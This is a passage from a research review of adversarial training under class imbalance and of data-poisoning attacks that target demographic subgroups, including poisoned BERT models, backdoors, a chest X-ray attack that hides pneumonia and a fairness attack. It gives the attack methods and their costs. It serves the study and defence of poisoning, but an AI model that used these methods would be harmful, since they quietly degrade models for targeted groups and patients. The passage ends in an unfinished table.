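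Hu and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on artificial bell-curve data, MNIST digits, and the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, with imbalance ratios from 1 to 10. When the classes were unequal in size, the gap in ordinary accuracy between the classes was wider after adversarial training in all three datasets. The extra gap grew with the imbalance on the artificial data and the digits. On the cats and dogs, it shrank to almost nothing at ratios of 5 and 10, because ordinary training already misclassified nearly all of the minority class. Hu and colleagues suggested that these photographs behave more like heavy-tailed data, and found them more scattered than the digits.

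### Rare classes in long-tailed data

Real image collections often have a long tail, meaning a few common classes and many rare ones. Researchers imitate this by removing images from a balanced dataset. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, so at a ratio of 100 the class sizes fall gradually from 500 to 5.

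In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied adversarial training to CIFAR-10 at different ratios. They reported average accuracy for all classes and for the rarest 80% of classes, which is enough to calculate the average for the two most common classes.

| Classes and imbalance ratio | No attack | Under attack | Correct answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rarest, ratio 10 | 68.9% | 24.5% | 65% |
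| Eight rarest, ratio 100 | 40.5% | 10.9% | 73% |
| Two commonest, ratio 10 | 96.0% | 77.6% | 19% |
| Two commonest, ratio 100 | 93.3% | 82.4% | 12% |

Comparing rare and common classes at a single imbalance ratio could be misleading because some classes, such as cats and dogs, are hard to protect even in balanced data. If the researchers shrank the classes in the dataset's usual order, cats and dogs were among the rare classes, and aeroplanes and cars were the two most common. Comparing the same classes at different ratios largely avoids this problem. As the other eight classes became rarer, the attack turned a larger share of their correct predictions into errors. The two most common classes became harder to attack, even though they had no more images than before. Both changes are consistent with a decision boundary that moves towards the rare classes.

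Most of the fall in robust accuracy on the rare classes still came from lower ordinary accuracy. If the attack had reversed 65% of correct answers at both ratios, robust accuracy would have fallen to about 14% instead of 10.9%. The change was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the share of correct answers reversed in the rare classes rose from 61% to 65% between ratios of 5 and 50.

These experiments reduce both the number of images in a class and the class's share of the data, so they cannot separate the two effects. A shortage of examples may contribute, since Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning.

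### Rebalancing adversarial training

Xian and colleagues compared ten methods on CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 100, using AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. The table below shows four of the results. Its first two columns of figures weight every class equally.

| Method | All classes, no attack | All classes, under attack | Rare classes, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 39.8% | 15.6% | 11.2% |
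| Adjustment for class frequency (AT-BSL) | 46.9% | 22.8% | 15.5% |
| Self-distillation | 47.2% | 23.1% | 16.1% |
| Xian and colleagues' method | 51.8% | 27.4% | 20.0% |

AT-BSL adjusts the network's scores during training according to how common each class is, so the network cannot do well just by favouring common classes. It also artificially varies the training images. In self-distillation, a teacher network trained on a balanced selection of the data guides the final network.

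Xian and colleagues modified adversarial training in two ways. First, they penalised changes to an image that take its internal features too far from those typical of its class. When a class has few images, the search for harmful changes can produce images whose features resemble no real member of the class, and learning to resist these does little good. Second, they kept the directions that the network uses for different classes evenly spread, so that common classes do not crowd rare ones. In a separate test, accuracy under attack on the rare classes was 12.1% with neither modification, 15.8% with the penalty alone, 14.9% with the even spacing alone, and 20.0% with both.

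Elsewhere, the paper gives 21.05% for the full method in the same setting, so the exact gain is slightly uncertain. Either figure is nearly double that of plain adversarial training, but the attack still succeeds on about four in five images from rare classes.

Zhang and colleagues instead varied the attacker's limit during training. Their formula raises the limit for rarer classes while keeping its average over all training images at 8 levels. With their CIFAR-10 settings and a ratio of 100, the limit is 5.6 levels for the most common class and 13.8 for the rarest. Larger changes to rare-class images push the boundary away from them, which offsets the majority classes' effect on the boundary.

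Varying the limit alone raised accuracy under attack on the rare classes of CIFAR-10 from 10.9% to 13.7%. Adjusting for class frequency raised it to 26.4%, and the two methods together raised it to 32.3%. On CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 50, varying the limit raised it only from 9.4% to 10.8%.

### Certifying robustness class by class

Certification calculates a lower bound on an input's boundary distance, meaning a size below which no change can alter the model's answer. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, turned an existing certified score for whole models into one for each class. For an input x with the correct label y, the score is

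g(x) = √(π/2) × max{p(y) − highest p among the other classes, 0},

where p is the model's confidence in a class. If the model gives "cat" 0.80 and "dog" 0.15, a photograph of a cat scores 1.25 × 0.65 = 0.81. Averaging g over the images in a class gives the class's score, and the difference between the highest and lowest class scores measures how uneven the model is.

Shah and colleagues applied this to 17 publicly available robust models for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. "Cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models, and "automobile" was the strongest in ten of the 17. Models with higher overall scores tended to have larger differences between classes. Part of that trend may arise because a model that scores close to zero on every class has little room for differences.

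The method needs no attacks, so checking a finished model takes little computation. But, like robust accuracy, the score counts ordinary errors against a class. The scores also depend on a setting that scales the model's confidence, and Shah and colleagues chose the value that made the ranking of models by score match their ranking by ordinary accuracy as closely as possible. A low score for a class is a reason to attack that class directly and count how many correct predictions become wrong.

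### From classes to demographic groups

A rare class is different from a small group. If a group has the same mix of correct answers as everyone else, its rarity gives the model no reason to favour one answer over another. In Hu and colleagues' formulas, R measures how common one answer is relative to the other, so it does not depend on the size of such a group. The long-tailed experiments have the same limitation, because they make answers rare rather than groups.

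The explanation based on class difficulty applies more easily to groups. If a group's images are more varied or of poorer quality, they may lie closer to images with a different label, and adversarial training might then protect them less. This could happen whether the group is large or small. Testing it would require comparing groups within each class, before and after adversarial training.

Few studies measure adversarial training by demographic group. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) does so on two standard tabular datasets, Adult (US census records used to predict income) and COMPAS (criminal records used to predict reoffending). It reports separate rates of correct positive and correct negative answers for white and Black people as the attack gets stronger. These rates are for adversarial training combined with fairness methods, so on their own they cannot isolate the effect of adversarial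 training or of a group's share of the training data.

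## Experiments that poison the training data of one group

The number of false examples an attacker needs to poison a group varies widely from group to group. In some experiments small groups are the easiest to poison, in others there is no link with size, and in one the smallest groups are the hardest. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers count the poisoned examples and measure the harm.

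### Choosing a group and poisoning it

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced group poisoning as a distinct kind of attack. The attacker can add examples to the training data but cannot see or change the genuine ones, or alter the finished model's inputs. The attacker also has a separate set of similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model on it.

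They defined target groups in two ways. The first selects everyone with certain recorded traits, such as a combination of race, sex and education. In the second, which needs no recorded traits, the attacker trains a model on the separate data, runs each example through it, and sorts the examples into about 100 clusters by the values in the model's last internal layer. Examples in the same cluster have similar values in that layer, though a person may not see any resemblance between them.

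The attacker takes examples of the group from the separate data, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training data. The poisoning rate is the number of mislabeled examples divided by the number of genuine examples from the group. For a group with 50 genuine examples, a rate of 2 means 100 mislabeled ones. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much the error rate rose on new examples from the group and from everyone else.

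The table gives the average rise in error, in percentage points, for the five worst-hit clusters in each experiment.

| Task and model | Rate 0.5 | Rate 1 | Rate 2 | Everyone else, rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records (Adult), small network | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 | 1.4 |
| Gender from faces (UTKFace), last layer retrained | 9.4 | 13.2 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| Gender from faces (UTKFace), all layers retrained | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
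| Opinion in film reviews (IMDB), last layers retrained | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| Opinion in film reviews (IMDB), all layers retrained | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |

These attacks can be very small. In a training set of 7,000, 29 false examples raised the error rate on one cluster of faces by 50 percentage points.

Results from the worst five of 100 clusters overstate the damage to a typical group, partly because some clusters rank worst by chance. The damage also varied widely among the worst clusters. When Jagielski and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the face model, poisoning at a rate of 2 caused 55.6 points of damage in the worst cluster but an average of 29.4 points in the worst ten.

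Poisoning also harmed some groups defined by recorded traits more than others. At a poisoning rate of 2, accuracy on Black women with a high-school education in the census data fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In the face data, it fell from 100% to 60% for people over 60 whom the dataset labels "Other" (mainly Latino and Middle Eastern), compared with a fall of 15.2 points for white people aged 30 to 45. The test set probably contained very few of the older people, so this difference is not strong evidence that a rare group is easier to poison. The largest drop for any trait-based group of faces was exactly 40 points at all three poisoning rates, which is typical of percentages calculated from a handful of cases.

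Poisoning usually did more damage to clusters than to groups defined by traits. On CIFAR-10, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 32.7 points when the clusters were based on the model's last layer, and 18.7 when they were based on the raw pixels. When the attacker used a different type of network to find the clusters, a large CIFAR-10 model lost about 16 points instead of 62. The effect of false labels apparently spreads most among examples that the attacked model treats as similar.

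A second experiment supports this explanation. Jagielski and colleagues took an existing attack that targets specific test images and ran it on 30 targets at a time. With 500 poisoned images, the attack changed the model's prediction for 13.4% of the targets when all 30 came from one cluster, but for only 7.2% when they were random images of the same class.

### Models that decide group by group

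Jagielski and colleagues proved that some models cannot be fully defended. Their proof concerns what they called locally dependent models, which give everyone in a group the same answer, based only on that group's training labels.

Suppose an attacker copies every example from the smallest group in the training data, reverses the labels, and adds the copies to the data. Each label then appears equally often in the group and, as in Konstantinov and Lampert's proof, no algorithm can tell from the data alone which version is genuine.

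If n training examples come from k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k of them, so n/k false examples are always enough to leave the learner with no basis for choosing the right answer for that group. When the groups are unequal in size, fewer are needed. In the paper's example, 1,000 examples come from five groups and the smallest group has a 1% share. The general limit is 200 false examples, but the smallest group will have only about ten genuine ones, so 20 false examples are enough with a probability above 99%. This is a direct example of the concentration effect described in the section on theory.

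The theorem has two conditions that a real system may not meet. The learner must have no outside information, so a small set of examples that a trusted person has checked could expose the attack. The model must also decide locally, and the neural networks in the experiments did so only in part. At a poisoning rate of 2, false examples outnumber genuine ones by two to one, so a model that followed the majority within each group would be wrong about every member with the original label. Yet no group's accuracy fell to zero. The networks were evidently still drawing on examples from outside the group. (Existing defences gave mixed results, partly because they sometimes discarded the group's genuine examples instead of the false ones.)

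### What makes a group cheap to poison

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans looked for the properties that make one group easier to poison than another. For each group, they searched for the smallest number of poisoned examples that would make a model misclassify at least half of the group's members, and divided this number by the size of the whole clean training set. Because this measure does not adjust for group size, it should show directly whether small groups take fewer poisoned examples.

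The researchers began with 1,430 artificial datasets, in which each example is a point on a plane and belongs to one of two classes. The datasets varied in the distance between the classes and the share of random labels. The researchers divided each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the members of one class in each cluster. This gave 12,317 groups that needed at least one poisoned example. They then attacked 2,736 groups in the Adult census data, each made up of people with incomes of $50,000 or less who shared up to three traits. All the models were linear classifiers, which separate the two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

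When the classes overlapped heavily, most groups took few poisoned examples to attack. In one such dataset of 2,000 points, even the hardest of the illustrated groups took only 70, or 3.5% of the dataset's size. In a dataset with well-separated classes, the number needed ranged from about 5% to nearly 36% of the dataset's size.

The researchers compared the difficulty of attacking a group with the group's size and with the clean model's accuracy and loss on it. None of these correlated strongly with difficulty in either the artificial data or the census data. Difficulty did correlate strongly with the difference in loss between two models. To calculate it, the researchers looked for a model that misclassifies at least half the group but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible, then subtracted the clean model's loss from that model's loss.

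A short calculation explains why this loss difference matters. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on the genuine and poisoned examples together. Call the model the attacker wants the target model. If there are n genuine examples and m poisoned ones, training will prefer the target model to the clean one only if

m × (loss saved on each poisoned example) ≥ n × (loss difference on each genuine example).

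Dividing both sides gives

m/n ≥ (loss difference) / (loss saved on each poisoned example).

Suppose there are 2,000 genuine examples, and switching to the target model lowers the loss on each poisoned example by 2. The attacker then needs at least 20 poisoned examples if the switch raises the average loss on the genuine examples by 0.02, and at least 300 if it raises that average by 0.3.

The loss difference includes the harm to the group, which grows with the group's size, and the harm to everyone else the new boundary misclassifies. For a straight boundary, the harm to others can be much larger. A slight tilt of the line may misclassify a group at the edge of the data while hardly affecting anyone else. If other members of the same class surround the group, the line has to move across them too, and the poison has to outweigh their genuine labels. This can happen even if the group lies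 close to the boundary. In one dataset, two groups had about the same size and distance from the boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, but attacking one took twice as many poisoned examples as attacking the other.

The same formula shows how these results fit with the theorem about locally dependent models. If a model can change its answer for one group without affecting any other, only that group's own examples counteract the poisoned ones. Group size can therefore determine how many poisoned examples an attack needs against a very flexible model, but have little effect on the number needed against a linear one.

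The researchers also examined whether people's circumstances explained why some groups in the census data were easier to poison than others. They compared groups that each made up 1% to 2% of the training data and that the clean model classified perfectly. Attacking such a group usually took fewer poisoned examples when many people with the same traits earned more than $50,000, because those people's genuine labels already matched the one the attacker wanted. But groups with similar proportions of high earners still differed widely. Among women in clerical jobs, attacking those listed as "not in family" required poisoned examples equal to 7% of the training set, or about 1,100, while attacking those listed as "unmarried" required 2%, or about 310.

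The finding about size applies only to groups in which the clean model classified more than half the members correctly. The researchers left out the rest, since these needed no attack. That removed 9,591 of 21,908 groups in the artificial data and 1,602 of 4,338 in the census data. If small groups were common among those removed, the analysis would miss part of the link between size and failure. The reported numbers of poisoned examples are also only upper estimates, because a better attack might need fewer.

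The clean model's performance helps predict how vulnerable an individual example is to poisoning, though it doesn't for groups. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tried to make networks misclassify 100 particular photographs of aeroplanes by altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, with a separate attempt for each of the nine wrong answers. The attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average. They always worked for 59% of the combinations of photograph and wrong answer, but worked less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

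Xu and colleagues could predict much of this variation without running any attacks. They repeatedly trained networks on clean data and recorded how often each photograph was classified correctly during training. Attacks succeeded about 94% of the time on photographs that these networks often got wrong. On photographs they consistently got right, the success rate was as low as 47% for some of the wrong answers the attacker aimed for. People from a poorly learned group could therefore be easy to target individually, even if the group as a whole is hard to poison. The study did not test this on demographic groups.

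### Larger models and the smallest groups

If small groups are easy to attack because models are flexible, larger models should be easier to poison. The results for faces and film reviews in the first table suggest this, because attacks worked better when all the layers were retrained than when only the last few were. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Fragile Giants* with 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, online comments and photographs of celebrities, using several model sizes for each.

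Their attacker reverses the labels of examples already in the training data instead of adding new examples. At a poisoning rate of 2, the attacker reverses two-thirds of the group's labels, leaving two false labels for every true one. At that rate, average damage was 89% higher in the largest model than in the smallest for the census records, 45% higher for the comments and 22% higher for the photographs. At a rate of 1, the differences were 82%, 27% and zero.

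Model size mattered most for groups of medium size. On a group of 314 non-toxic comments annotated as mentioning Buddhists, the small language model BERT Tiny lost only 2 points of accuracy, while the larger BERT Medium lost 82. In the largest groups, damage was heavy for every model and, at a rate of 2, differed by only 1 or 2 points between models. The poison made up so much of the training set that even a rigid model adapted to it.

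The smallest groups were the hardest to poison. The average damage to them was about 4 points for the comments and 9 for the photographs, even at high poisoning rates. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models did not extend the false labels to other members of these groups. A network that memorises a few false examples as exceptions may still classify the other members correctly.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why this seems to contradict the earlier results on faces, where an average of 38 false examples per cluster did 38.5 points of damage. The face clusters contained people whom the model already treated as similar, while the people in Gupta and colleagues' groups share annotations such as hair colour, age and build, which may have little bearing on how a model learns to recognise gender. The face clusters also made up a larger share of a much smaller training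 set.

Another possible reason is that most of the smallest groups consisted of toxic comments, such as the 37 that mentioned Hindus. Toxic comments are the rarer class in this dataset, so the models may have misclassified many of them before the attack, which would limit how much further the attack could lower accuracy.

The result also depends on how one measures the attacker's effort. At a rate of 2, average damage was 48 points for the 314 comments mentioning Buddhists and 79 points for 5,541 non-toxic comments about other religions, so the larger group was more vulnerable at the same rate. But that rate meant reversing about 209 labels in the smaller group and about 3,694 in the larger one. Damage per 100 reversed labels was about 23 points for the smaller group and about 2 for the larger. An attacker who can corrupt only a few hundred labels would therefore do far more harm to the smaller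 group. The very smallest groups might still be poor targets, because reversing most of their labels did so little damage.

### Missed pneumonia in chest X-rays

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) poisoned a medical model's training data one demographic group at a time. They used 26,684 chest X-rays that doctors had annotated for signs of pneumonia, about 18,500 of them for training. In each experiment they chose a group and changed some of its labels from "pneumonia" to "no finding", so that the model would learn to miss the disease in that group. The 17 groups were the two sexes, five age bands and the ten combinations of sex and age. For each group, they changed 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the positive labels.

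Their main outcome was the miss rate, the proportion of patients with pneumonia whom the model classifies as healthy. They subtracted the overall miss rate from the group's miss rate and fitted a logistic curve to show how this gap varied as they changed more labels. They used the steepness of the curve as a vulnerability score. A score above zero means that the group's miss rate rose relative to the overall rate as they changed more labels.

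| Targeted group | Share of training data | Vulnerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 56% | 3.59 |
| Female | 44% | 3.91 |
| Aged 0–20 | 6% | 3.85 |
| Aged 20–40 | 25% | 3.11 |
| Aged 40–60 | 44% | 0.94 |
| Aged 60–80 | 24% | 2.54 |
| Male, aged 0–20 | 3% | 3.16 |
| Female, aged 0–20 | 2% | −0.18 |

The table leaves out patients over 80 because Kulkarni and colleagues considered that group too small for firm conclusions. It also leaves out the other combinations of sex and age, whose scores ranged from 1.24 to 2.72.

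The smallest age band was the most vulnerable and the largest was the least. The age ranking was the same in two other types of network, but the ranking of the sexes changed, with males having the higher score in both.

The pattern does not hold when sex and age are combined. Boys and young men had the highest score of any combination, but girls and young women, who were fewer still, had the lowest. When Kulkarni and colleagues changed the girls' labels, the attack affected boys more than girls, and the boys' score was 1.99. When they changed the boys' labels, the girls' score was 2.45. The model evidently processed X-rays of young patients of both sexes similarly, so a false label on one could influence its prediction for the other. Chance may also have had a large effect, because the test set contained only 137 X-rays of girls, with and without pneumonia.

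Common checks could miss an attack like this. When Kulkarni and colleagues changed 75% of the positive labels for patients aged 0–20, the group's miss rate rose significantly, but neither overall performance nor the group's own AUROC changed significantly. AUROC is a widely used measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. The model still ranked most young patients in about the right order, but it gave more of those with pneumonia a score below the cut-off for a positive diagnosis.

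### How the measure changes the ranking

Kulkarni and colleagues tried three vulnerability measures before choosing one. Across the 17 groups, the rank correlation between vulnerability and number of training examples was −0.87 and −0.89 on the two measures they did not choose, so smaller groups appeared more vulnerable. On the measure they chose, the correlation was +0.34 (p = 0.18), so there was no clear link with group size. They preferred this measure because it also identifies other groups that an attack affects.

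The two strong correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because both measures compare the group with an overall figure that includes the group. Let s be the group's share of the patients whom the miss rate covers. Then

overall miss rate = s × (group's miss rate) + (1 − s) × (everyone else's miss rate).

Subtracting this from the group's miss rate gives

gap to overall = (1 − s) × (gap to everyone else).

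Suppose an attack raises the targeted group's miss rate by 10 points and leaves everyone else's unchanged. If the group makes up 6% of patients, its gap to the overall figure grows by 0.94 × 10 = 9.4 points. If the group makes up 44%, the gap grows by only 0.56 × 10 = 5.6 points. The harm is the same, but the larger group pulls the overall figure up with it and so appears less affected. (Strictly, s should be the group's share of test patients with pneumonia, which may differ from its share of the training data.)

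If an attack harmed every group equally, smaller groups would still have larger gaps to the overall figure, and the rank correlation between group size and gap would be −1. Correlations of −0.87 and −0.89 therefore cannot show that small groups are harmed more. The 17 groups also overlap, since each patient belongs to three of them, so they provide fewer than 17 independent pieces of evidence.

The adopted score has a different weakness. The attack on female patients gave them a score of 3.91 and male patients a score of −3.91. Under the formula, the two sexes' gaps to the overall figure should differ in size, because their shares differ. The equal and opposite scores suggest that the fitted curve used only whether a group did worse than the overall figure, not by how much. If so, the score depends on a group's starting point and not on its share. A group that was behind both before and after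 the attack would score near zero however much its miss rate rose. Kulkarni and colleagues note that patients over 80 scored only 0.89 despite a large gap. The girls' score of −0.18 therefore does not prove that the attack left them unharmed.

Comparing each group's miss rate before and after the attack would avoid both problems. Comparing each group's miss rate with everyone else's, instead of with the overall rate, would also avoid them.

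None of the three measures accounts for how many labels the attacker had to change. Patients aged 40–60 supplied 7.6 times as many training X-rays as those aged 0–20. If pneumonia was equally common in both groups, the attacker had to change 7.6 times as many labels in the older group to alter half of its positive labels. If changing the same percentage of labels did equal harm to both groups, an attacker could therefore do that harm to the younger group with far fewer changes.

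The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is important because an attacker may have access to only a limited number of records. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a medical model regardless of the size of the training set. They describe a hypothetical insider who adds 250 poisoned images to a collection of a million, so that the model misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. Many of the studies behind the figure concern backdoors, in which the model fails when a chosen signal appears in the input. Group poisoning has no such signal, and its false examples have to compete with the group's genuine ones, so the same number may not be enough for a large group. For language models, *Pretraining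 Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests that languages with little online text may be easier for an attacker to saturate.

To measure the effect of a group's share of the training data, researchers would have to vary that share and the number of false labels independently. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) takes this approach with five tabular and two medical imaging datasets. It removes a chosen fraction of the disadvantaged group from the training data, and separately changes a chosen fraction of that group's positive labels to negative. This lets researchers compare a group with itself at different shares, so differences in anatomy or image quality between groups cannot explain the result.

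### Whether the model can tell the groups apart

False labels about one group can harm that group in particular only if the model can distinguish its members from other people. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tests this by changing 25% of one group's positive labels to negative in several medical imaging datasets and comparing the resulting models with models trained on the original labels. The group was harmed more in datasets where the model could more easily distinguish the groups. Where it could not distinguish them, the correct labels of other patients largely offset the false ones.

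In one experiment on chest X-rays, where only one sex had incorrect labels, accuracy also fell for the other sex. According to the primer, the model learned a separate rule for each sex, so it had fewer examples to learn each rule from. Separate rules can therefore make a model less accurate for everyone and make each group easier to poison.

Removing information about the group should then weaken the attack. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) tests this on models that predict lung cancer from an existing model's numerical summaries of CT scans. The researchers changed up to 100% of the cancer labels for one sex. With the original summaries, the difference in error rates between the sexes rose to almost 1 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. After they used training to reduce the demographic information in the summaries, the measure never exceeded 0.046.

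The second figure means that the model treated the sexes alike, but it may have treated both badly. If a model cannot distinguish men from women, false labels for men can also distort its predictions for women, and both may suffer equally. Accuracy for each sex would show whether the change protected the targeted patients or only spread the harm.

### An attack on fairness itself

An attacker can try to make the model favour one group over another, rather than raise one group's error rate. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong start from the most extreme case, in which the model gives every member of one group the favourable answer and every member of the other the unfavourable one. They proved that an attacker who can add unlimited poisoned records can force this result on naive Bayes, a simple model that combines evidence from features as if they were unrelated.

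Their practical attack works with fewer records and other types of model. The attacker trains a stand-in model on the data and looks for people whose predicted outcome goes against the desired pattern, such as a member of the favoured group whom the model would refuse a loan. The attacker copies some of these people's records, changes the outcomes in the copies to fit the pattern, adds the copies to the data and retrains the stand-in. After building 100 poisoned datasets, the attacker keeps the one with the best balance between unfairness and accuracy.

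Chan and Tong tested the attack on four types of model and three datasets, covering credit, drug use and reoffending, with groups defined by gender. They measured unfairness by the equalised odds difference. This is the larger of two differences between the groups, one in how often the model gives the favourable answer to people who should receive it, and the other in how often it gives that answer to people who should not. The attack increased this measure by between 0.16 and 0.83, and in four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset the measure reached its maximum of 1.

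Those results required as many poisoned records as genuine ones, far more than in most of the other experiments. The attack is meant to preserve overall performance, but accuracy fell by 4 to 42 percentage points. Such losses are hard to avoid in the extreme case where a model decides by gender alone. Based on the datasets' figures, that model would be right for only about 51% of people in the reoffending data, 59% in the drug data and 62% in the credit data.

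In one case, an earlier attack had much of the same effect on fairness with a smaller loss of accuracy. With logistic regression on the reoffending data, it raised the equalised odds difference by 0.67 and lowered accuracy by 13 points, while Chan and Tong's attack raised the difference by 0.77 and lowered accuracy by 28 points. An attacker who wants to stay hidden might prefer the earlier attack because the drop in accuracy is smaller.

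These experiments also do not show that making up a small share of the data makes a group easier to harm, because the disadvantaged gender made up 68% of the credit records, 50% of the drug records and 81% of the reoffending records.

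## Experiments where helping a group and defending against attack conflict

Many methods for helping small groups give more weight to training examples that are hard for the model to learn, on the assumption that they come from neglected groups. Many defences against poisoning discard the same kind of example because an attacker may have planted it. A rare genuine example and a poisoned one can both have a high loss and resemble little else in the data. Giving such examples more weight may therefore strengthen an attack, and discarding them may remove a group from the data. A related conflict arises when engineers require equal error rates across groups.

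### Methods that amplify poison

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods that need no group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and repeats them 50 or 100 times when training the final network. GEORGE clusters the training examples by a network's internal features, then applies group DRO to the clusters.

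The researchers combined these methods with three attacks. The first, a backdoor attack, adds mislabelled images with a small white square in one corner, so that the network will misclassify other images with the square. On Waterbirds, the added images showed landbirds on land labelled "waterbird" and made up 1% of the training images, close to the 1.2% that were genuine waterbirds on land. The second attack was group poisoning with false labels. The third, gradient matching, slightly alters correctly labelled images to make the network misclassify five chosen test images.

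JTT selected 98% to 100% of the poisoned images for repetition, compared with 95% to 97% of the smallest group and at most 10% of the large groups. To measure the effect, the researchers also ran each method with the poison removed by hand from the examples it amplified, but not from the training data.

| Method, dataset and attack | Attack success, poison not amplified | Attack success, method as designed | Worst-group accuracy, poison not amplified | Worst-group accuracy, method as designed |
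|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 0.3% | 97.7% | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.5% | 20.4% | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.4% | 15.8% | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, group poisoning | 0.8% | 31.4% | 82.3% | 61.6% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, gradient matching | 13.3% | 20.0% | 75.9% | 76.1% |

For group poisoning, attack success is the relative loss of accuracy in the targeted group. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was the same whether the backdoor worked almost always or almost never, so an engineer who checked only worst-group accuracy would miss the attack. The gradient-matching result is weak evidence because the experiment used five target images and three runs, and the difference is a single image.

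Whether JTT is worth using depends on how much poison the data contain. On CelebA with 0.5% group poisoning, worst-group accuracy was 83.3% with JTT and 41.1% with ordinary training, but the targeted group lost 6.3% of its accuracy with JTT and only 0.1% with ordinary training. With 2% poison, JTT's worst-group accuracy was only 48.2%, compared with 45.6% for ordinary training, and the targeted group lost 46.8% of its accuracy with JTT.

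Repeating the selected examples less often did not solve the problem. The backdoor on Waterbirds succeeded 66.6% of the time with 20 repetitions, compared with 20.4% with 100.

The false examples in these attacks mostly came from large groups, so the results do not show that small groups are easier to poison. When the attacker made the CelebA backdoor images from blond men, the smallest group, the attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time, compared with 91% to 98% for images from the other three groups. This is likely because the first network already tends to misclassify blond men as dark-haired, so the false label matches its prediction and JTT does not repeat the image.

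### Why a high loss does not identify the group

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved a result about methods that select examples by their loss. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the first network gives the correct one an average probability of 0.95 for landbirds on land and 0.30 for waterbirds on land. If an attacker copies landbirds on land and reverses their labels, the false labels have an average probability of 0.05, because the two probabilities add up to one. A label with a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of −ln 0.05 = 3.0, while one with a probability of 0.30 gives a loss of 1.2. A method that amplifies high-loss images would therefore select the poisoned images before the waterbirds on land.

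Under the theorem, a poisoned example will probably have a higher loss than a genuine one if the probabilities vary little within each group. This condition is strict. In the worked example, guaranteeing the result 90% of the time requires the probabilities to have a standard deviation of at most about 0.03. The proof also assumes that the network is no more wrong about any genuine group than about the poison, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion.

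A method can't reliably separate poison from the examples it should amplify by discarding those with the highest losses and amplifying those just below them. An attacker can choose images that the network has learned less well, so that their false labels produce a lower loss. On CelebA, the average loss was 0.07 for dark-haired men and 0.79 for blond women, yet a backdoor made from images of blond women still succeeded 91% of the time.

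### Defences that discard rare examples

The same researchers tested EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes training examples that affect the model's parameters differently from other examples. It removed nearly all the poison, but also most of the smallest group. To measure the harm, they compared EPIc with a version that could not remove examples from underrepresented groups.

On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 54.8% with this protection and 40.5% without it, while overall accuracy was about 94% either way. On Waterbirds, the loss in worst-group accuracy was 3 to 7 points, which is no larger than the variation between the only three runs.

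Defences for federated learning had a similar effect. In federated learning, many users train copies of a model on their own data and a server combines their updates. The server can limit an attacker's influence by using the median of the updates instead of the mean. Taking the median lowered worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Another defence, which discards the most extreme values before averaging, lowered worst-group accuracy by 45.7 points and overall accuracy by 10.6.

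Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues then combined the two approaches on Waterbirds. EPIc marked suspicious examples, and JTT did not repeat them. If EPIc stopped early, it missed enough poison for the backdoor to work. If it ran long enough to bring the attack's success rate below 1%, it also marked so many genuine rare birds that worst-group accuracy fell by more than 35 points. With a perfect detector that marked only the poison, worst-group accuracy was above 80% and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. The two goals are therefore compatible on this dataset, but it is difficult to distinguish the poison from the genuine rare birds.

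### Fairness constraints and boundary distance

If engineers know which group each training example belongs to, they can add a fairness constraint, which limits or penalises differences between groups. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2022) studied a penalty on differences in loss, intended to make error rates more equal. They proved that, in a simple model, this penalty reduces the average distance from examples to the decision boundary.

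Their model has two equally large groups whose scores follow bell curves, one more spread out than the other. The easy and hard classes used earlier to explain adversarial training fit it, with means of −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. If d is the distance between the means and K is the ratio of the standard deviations, the cut-off that gives both groups the same error rate is

(mean of the easy group) + d / (K + 1) = −2 + 4/3 = −0.67.

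The table compares it with two cut-offs, one that gives the fewest errors without an attacker and one that gives the fewest when an attacker can shift scores by up to 0.5.

| Cut-off | Error, easy / hard group | Error under attack, easy / hard group | Average distance, easy / hard group | Average distance, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
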